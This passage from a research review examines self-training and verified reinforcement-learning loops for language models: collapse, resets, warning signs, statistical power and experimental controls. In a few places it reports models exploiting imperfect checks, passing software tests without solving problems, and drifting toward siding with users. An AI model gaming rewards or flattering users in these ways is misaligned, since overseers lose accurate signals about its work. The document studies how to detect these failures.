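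Both models ended with higher accuracy on unseen puzzles than models rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the self-assigned rewards became less accurate as training exploited the model's checking mistakes. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. A fairly unreliable check was therefore enough to sustain improvement on this task.

The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the version without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of the prompts.

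He et al. argue that outside checks are a better way to sustain long runs because they stay equally reliable as the model improves. This is true of arithmetic checks and sound proof checkers. It is less certain for software tests, which cover only some inputs, because a more capable model may find more ways to pass them without solving the problem. Lin's experiments also show that training can fail for reasons unrelated to the check.

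### Long runs of verified reinforcement learning

Some long runs with outside checks have succeeded. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with automatic checks. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

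Scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from correct formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong tags. The model made little progress on several harder kinds of puzzle.

The team divided this loop into eight successive runs and changed the settings when a validation score fell or stopped improving. In the third run, answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, so the team added a penalty for unfinished answers. When gains levelled off in the fifth run, the team doubled the number of answers per problem. The loop therefore had human judgement guiding its training as well as correct rewards.

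*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a related model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps. It compares continuing to generate 16 answers per problem with generating 512.

| Answers per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
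| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 answers, two of the three scores peaked and then fell slightly. With 512 answers, all three were still rising when the experiment ended, although the total gains were only 1.3 to 2.2 points. The plateau was therefore not a fixed limit of the model or the check.

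The proposed explanation is that raising the probability of sampled solutions can lower the probability of correct solutions that were not sampled. A solution with a 1% probability has an 85% chance of being absent from 16 answers, but only a 0.6% chance of being absent from 512. Larger samples also supply more usable problems. At 512 answers per problem, 62% of the generated answers came from problems with both successes and failures, compared with 41% at 16.

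Training with proof checkers has led to both continued gains and late deterioration. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs include proofs that a computer can check. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, and the run then showed signs of over-optimisation. The run made about 200,000 calls to the checker and went through its training problems 13 times.

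In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model repaired the annotations that a proof checker needs. Its success rate on unseen tasks rose from 3.1% to 68.8% and was still improving when the training budget ran out. Almost no repairs passed the full check at first, so the early learning signal came from partial credit for each part of a proof.

### What resets add

Several of these loops use a reset, but the word refers to different operations. In *Scaling Up RL*, a reset keeps the model's current weights, makes the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and clears the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. The best evidence that this helps comes from the first two runs. When the first run continued without a reset, scores on programming-contest problems fell sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept improving.

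Later resets coincided with new data, new penalties or more answers per problem, so the effect of the resets alone is unknown. The KL penalty was also very weak, with $\beta=0.0001$. Clearing the optimiser's memory may have mattered as much as replacing the reference, but the experiments did not test the two separately.

In theory, replacing the reference only weakens the penalty, as it does under repeated selection by a judge. Training for $k$ ideal stages gives the same result as one stage with a penalty $k$ times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared training with and without resets, using a learned reward model. After 1,200 steps, the learned reward was about the same, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Resets must therefore also affect the path that training takes. Whether they offer the same benefit with a fully correct reward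 is an open question.

Going back to earlier weights can undo damage that a new reference leaves in place. Lin restarted training from three points in the 200-step run and continued for 20 steps from each. The model from step 50 reached 81% and the one from step 100 reached 77%, but the one from step 150 fell to zero.

Starting every campaign from the best earlier model did not always prevent collapse. In one of Lin's three runs that combined GRPO with early stopping, the eighth and ninth campaigns ended at 33% to 34%. The tenth started from the ninth's best model, peaked at 35% and ended at zero.

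## What short runs hide and how to detect it

A run of two or three rounds cannot show a failure that begins later, as one did in Lin's tenth campaign. It can also miss damage that has already begun, because the score researchers watch may still be improving.

### A score that improves before it collapses

In *Silent Collapse*, for example, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for ten rounds. After each round, Zhang measured perplexity on held-out text and the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. The table also shows a run in which 10% of the training data was real in every round.

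| Round | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

An experiment that stopped after two rounds would have shown perplexity falling by a quarter. By round 10, perplexity was nearly seven times its starting value. Entropy fell from the first round on, which Zhang presents as an early warning.

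The entropy warning is weaker than it looks. Zhang's warning threshold is half the starting entropy, here 1.74. A model counts as collapsed once its perplexity rises above five times its lowest value and stays there. The warning came at round 4 and the collapse at round 7. But perplexity had more than doubled from its low of 23.0 by round 4, so someone watching perplexity alone would have noticed the problem in the same round. In the run with 10% real data, entropy fell below the threshold at round 2, yet perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended slightly below its starting value.

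The mix of training data may explain the sudden turn. In Zhang's runs on TinyStories, the planned share of generated text rose from 25% in the first round to 100% from the fourth round on. The GPT-2 run probably followed the same schedule, since its entropy fell much less in round 1 than it did in the run with 90% generated text. If so, perplexity doubled in the first round that used only generated text, and the earlier rounds looked good partly because they still included real data.

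Zhang repeated the TinyStories run with five seeds. The median run crossed the entropy threshold at round 4 and collapsed at round 6. Zhang states that all five runs crossed the threshold before collapsing, but the published quartiles don't fit that statement. Under the usual definition of quartiles, they imply that at least two runs crossed the threshold at round 6 or later and at most one collapsed after round 6, so at least one run did not cross the threshold before it collapsed.

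Zhang also tested whether later models are harder to repair by further training models from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one run on generated text mixed with a little real text. With 0.5% real text and 400 gradient steps, their perplexities ended at 64, 57, 92 and 124. With 10% real text and 1,600 steps, all four ended between 37 and 41. The later models seem to have been harder to repair, but at least 90% of the repair data was generated, so the test cannot separate recovery from further damage.

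*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that collapse can be hard to undo. In its experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions and was rewarded for self-consistency, with a bonus for exploring other answers. At some bonus strengths, a fresh model avoided collapse, but a model that had already collapsed did not recover.

Zhang proposes reducing the share of generated text whenever entropy falls. This prevented collapse in all five TinyStories runs, which ended with an average perplexity of 11.9. But holding the share constant at 27%, the average under the adaptive method, did slightly better at 10.9, and a shuffled schedule reached 11.6. The benefit apparently came from using less generated text rather than from reacting to entropy. Zhang fairly points out that nobody would know the right constant share in advance.

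### Warnings and false alarms

A warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears in healthy runs. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) therefore set an acceptable false-alarm rate of 3% to 7% before comparing detectors of runaway feedback in stock markets and film recommendations. No detector met this standard in either domain. Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm, and another raised one in 37% of normal market periods but only 25% of the periods that led to a crisis. Mullett has not yet run this comparison on language models.

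In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested a rule for predicting collapse in language-model agents. The agents learned household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In runs that collapsed, they ended up making nearly perfect predictions but completing almost no tasks. The rule is based on how much the extra reward varies within a group of attempts. It predicted all three collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few runs, however, its true detection rate could be as low as 30%, and its false-alarm rate as high as 40%.

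### Rising accuracy and narrowing answers

Researchers can see some losses within a few rounds if they measure more than accuracy. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. In each round, a model wrote 50 answers per problem, and they used the known correct answers to select data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or the two in alternation. Pass@1 generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds, counting the initial fine-tuning. These models are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

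The team examined one of them, Mistral 7B, more closely. With alternating methods, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 72.8%, but both its correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that the first model had failed and a later model solved. The first model solved nearly all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The evidence is convincing for mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but weak for the common-sense questions, which had only five options, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 64 attempts.

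Results on harder, unfamiliar problems were mixed. The team trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with alternation. It rose with DPO, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained by alternation improved on MATH, so alternation does not always lower accuracy there.

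The distance from the starting model can also reveal a change that barely appears in the score. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight programming model whose reward came from running its code. In a second version, they also trained the same weights to compare programs and repair failed ones. The outside test was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

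| Version | Round | Pass rate in training | HumanEval pass@1 | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | not reported | 79.6% | 0 |
| Code rewards only | 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.0024 |
| With comparison and repair | 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 0.0003 |
| With comparison and repair | 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.0822 |
| With comparison and repair | 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 0.0957 |

After one round, the combined training looked harmless. By round 5, it had moved the model 34 times as far from its starting point as code rewards alone had, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its HumanEval score was only about four problems lower, and Batjargal and Tomuro, who ran one seed, do not claim the difference is significant. KL divergence gave the clearer signal, but it measures only how much a model has changed, not whether the change is harmful.

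### Forecasting a long run from a short one

Two research teams have tried to predict how longer training will go from experiments that use less compute. He et al. propose the Model Collapse Step. They train a model on majority-vote rewards and record the step at which reward accuracy, or how often those rewards match the correct ones, falls below 1%. Models that reach this step later should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards are based on correct answers.

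Across seven models from three families, a model's collapse step correlated strongly with its gain on a competition test after one pass of ordinary training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than pass@k did. With settings chosen to make models collapse quickly, measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training.

The Model Collapse Step is measured by running one loop until it fails, and it predicts how the same model will respond to a different kind of training, not when a loop will fail. Three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation could reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues also list the method as needing no correct answers, but while the training doesn't need them, measuring reward accuracy does.

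*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) estimates the chance that an image generator will lose the typical examples of a rare category within six rounds of training. In each round, a new model trains on 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by its predecessor.

In the main image experiment, T-shirts were the common category and bags were the rare one. The "rare region" contains every image that a classifier labels as a bag. Its "core" contains only those that the classifier scores at least as high as the median real bag. A run fails if the core's share of the output after round 6 is less than half its share in the real data.

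The region and its core can move in opposite directions. In one setting, each new model trained on the previous model's images with random noise added. After six rounds, bags still made up more than a fifth of the output, but the core had shrunk to 57% of its original share. Counting bags alone would have missed this loss, because the noise had turned some T-shirts into images that passed for bags while making typical bags less typical.

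To forecast the risk, the team splits each round into two parts. If a model produces rare images at a known rate, probability theory gives the exact chance of every possible number of them in the next training set. To learn how a new model responds to that number, the team trains many models for a single round each. Combining the parts gives the risk of failure after six rounds:

$$R=\mu P_0P_1P_2P_3P_4P_5h$$

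Here $\mu$ lists the chance of each possible number of rare examples in the first training set. Each matrix $P_t$ gives the chances of moving from one number to another in a round, and $h$ gives, for each number, the chance that a model trained on that many rare examples fails. If the model only copied frequencies, we could calculate every $P_t$ from probability theory alone. A neural network also distorts the frequencies, and the single-round experiments measure those distortions.

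The predicted failure rate was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten types of generator trained on simple two-dimensional data. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a diffusion model that used DDIM, a standard deterministic sampling method. This model's rare outputs moved further from the core every round, so early rounds were a poor guide to later ones.

The team's check for this problem compares the core's share of the rare region after rounds 3 and 5. It therefore needs a run of at least five rounds, which removes part of the advantage of a short experiment. The team applied the check to five more generators and classed four as stable. Two of those met every accuracy criterion, and the other two narrowly missed. The main forecasts also relied on examples saved from short loops at rounds 0, 1, 3 and 5, so they did not come from single rounds alone.

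The method saves computation. On images without added noise, it reached an average error of 4.0 points after training 5,694 small models, while interpolating between complete loops still gave an error of 6.4 points after training 18,816. But researchers must take new measurements when they change the loop. In one setting with noise, measurements taken without noise predicted that 9% of runs would fail, but 35% did. Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, and training thousands of large ones would be impractical. Their method also requires researchers to decide in advance which rare outputs matter.

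### How many rounds it takes to see slow drift

Slow drift may be present from the first round but too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose a model's tendency to side with the user grows by 0.5 percentage points per round, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. That is roughly the sampling error of a 500-question test. If a researcher fits a straight line to $n$ checkpoints, one per round, the standard error of its slope is

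$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average round number. The error falls quickly as the run gets longer, because extra rounds add measurements and also give the drift more time to accumulate. The last column shows the chance that the slope will differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

| Checkpoints, including the start | Total drift | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the drift |
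|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 points | 0.89 | 9% |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 0.63 | 12% |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 0.22 | 62% |
| 20 | 9.5 points | 0.08 | over 99% |

A three-round run, with four checkpoints, would miss this drift about nine times out of ten. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target, takes 12 checkpoints. To reach 80% in three rounds, the researcher would have to cut the measurement error to about 0.4 points, which would take roughly 25 times as many test questions. Faster drift is easier to detect. The judge that picks one style 55% of the time shifts that style by about 1.7 points per round at first, and three rounds would detect that shift about half the time.

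### Why one long run is not enough

The calculation assumes that errors at different checkpoints are independent. In a loop, a chance change in one round can persist because it affects the next round's data. Suppose the model's tendency also shifts randomly each round, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and that these shifts accumulate. The standard error of the slope over 20 checkpoints is then about 0.26, more than three times the earlier figure, so even a steady-looking trend in a single run could be due to chance. Repeating the loop with new random seeds helps, because a real trend should recur across runs despite different chance shifts in each.

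The random seed can also determine whether a run fails. In one set of Wang's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the runs with two of the three seeds collapsed, while the third produced the best result of any run that trained on the real prediction signal.

Differences between seeds can easily hide moderate effects. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers need about 16 seeds per version of an experiment for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. They need about 44 for a 3-point difference and about 98 for a 2-point difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives similar numbers for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, with about 11 seeds for a 6.3-point effect and 40 for a 3.2-point effect. But the language and length of that model's reasoning hardly varied across the same seeds, so researchers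 may need far fewer runs to detect a change in style than in accuracy.

Measuring how much scores fluctuate within one run is no substitute for repeating the run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights each, changing the random starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs. This helps identify noisy benchmarks, but the correlation doesn't mean the two kinds of variation are equally large. The experiment also used ordinary pretraining, so random changes in one model did not carry over into the next model's data, as they can in self-training.

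Heineman and colleagues found that averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces noise. In a self-training loop, it is best to average checkpoints within a round, since averaging across rounds would make drift between them harder to see.

With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between more seeds and more rounds per seed. The table compares ways to divide 60 rounds, using the same measurement error and random movements as above.

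| Runs | Rounds per run | Standard error of the average slope | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.24 | ±0.50 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.19 | ±0.42 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.16 | ±0.40 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.14 | ±0.62 |

Three long runs have the smallest standard error but the largest margin of error, because three results give a poor estimate of how much runs differ. Under these assumptions, six runs of ten rounds work best. But extra seeds can make up for missing rounds only when drift is steady. For example, twenty runs of three rounds would all end before a collapse at round 6.

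### Designing an experiment with an agent and a judge

These results suggest how to test whether an agent and its judge change each other's preferences over time. The agent writes answers, the judge chooses which ones the agent trains on, and both may train in every round. To find the cause of a change, the experiment needs several versions with the same starting models, prompts and number of gradient steps.

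| Version | What the agent trains on | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Its own answers, chosen by the current judge | Trains every round |
| Frozen judge | Its own answers, chosen by the starting judge | Never changes |
| Random choice | Its own answers, chosen at random | None |
| Human data | Answers written by people | None |

Comparing the full loop with the frozen-judge version would show the effect of letting the judge change. Comparing the frozen-judge version with random choice would show the effect of the judge's original preferences. Comparing random choice with human data would show the effect of training on the agent's own text, because the two differ in who wrote the answers.

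*VeriFine* (2026) shows why experiments need a control that selects training examples at random. In that study, a judge picked the examples used to train models that reason about physical tasks. The models' score rose from 60.6 to 67.7 in the first round, but random selection raised it to 64.0, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on the judge's choices. Wang found a more extreme case when training agents to predict their next observation. With one seed, agents trained on correct predictions scored 68.6, while those trained on shuffled or random text averaged 78.8.

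An outside judge that never changes should score every version, and the loop should have no access to its scores or test prompts. Huang and colleagues found that the prompts matter as well as the judge. In their driving simulations, some updates improved performance on the loop's own test scenes but reduced it in an unfamiliar city. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have accepted 8 of 15 such updates if it had scored only the loop's own scenes. In the robot-arm runs where the gap between reported and real gains exceeded ten percentage points, it typically first did so in round 3.

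Scores from the loop's own judge are still useful if the researchers save the starting judge. Let $J_t(A_t)$ be the average score that the judge from round $t$ gives to the agent's answers from that round. The change since the start is then

$$J_t(A_t)-J_0(A_0)=\big[J_t(A_t)-J_0(A_t)\big]+\big[J_0(A_t)-J_0(A_0)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two judges on the same answers, and the second compares two sets of answers under the same judge. Suppose the average score rises from 6.0 to 7.5, but the starting judge gives the new answers only 6.4. Then 1.1 points of the increase come from the change in the judge and 0.4 from the change in the answers. The outside judge is still needed to tell whether the 0.4 points reflect better answers or a bias the starting judge already had.

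In each round, researchers should also measure the current model's KL divergence from the starting model and compare the two on variety of answers, pass@k, and choices on questions unrelated to the training task, because small changes between neighbouring rounds can add up unnoticed. For a rare behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, they should count clear examples separately from borderline ones. Checking the judge against human ratings in every round would show whether its accuracy is changing. If the main test has a time limit, *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating it with a longer one, which can expose losses that the shorter test misses.

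The team should save both models after every round, along with all answers (including those the judge rejected), scores and random seeds. If someone later suspects a drift that nobody thought to measure, they can test the old models for it. A researcher could also restart from round 5 with a frozen judge, or give a model from a late round real data to see whether it recovers.

Before the first round, the team should set the number of rounds and seeds, choose the smallest drift worth detecting, and define collapse. Repeated checks make false discoveries more likely. A researcher who tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

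Huang and colleagues avoid this problem with a confidence interval that stays valid however often they check it. Their test compares the old and new models on successive pairs of trials. It accepts the update once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below. If the testing budget runs out first, the loop returns to the old model. On driving updates with known effects, the test accepted 11 of the 12 real improvements and none of the 59 that made performance worse.

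An experiment on drift should use such an interval to judge the evidence but not return to the old model, because that would interrupt the process under study. It should run through the last planned round even if the score peaks early, and continue for a few rounds after any collapse to see whether the model recovers.
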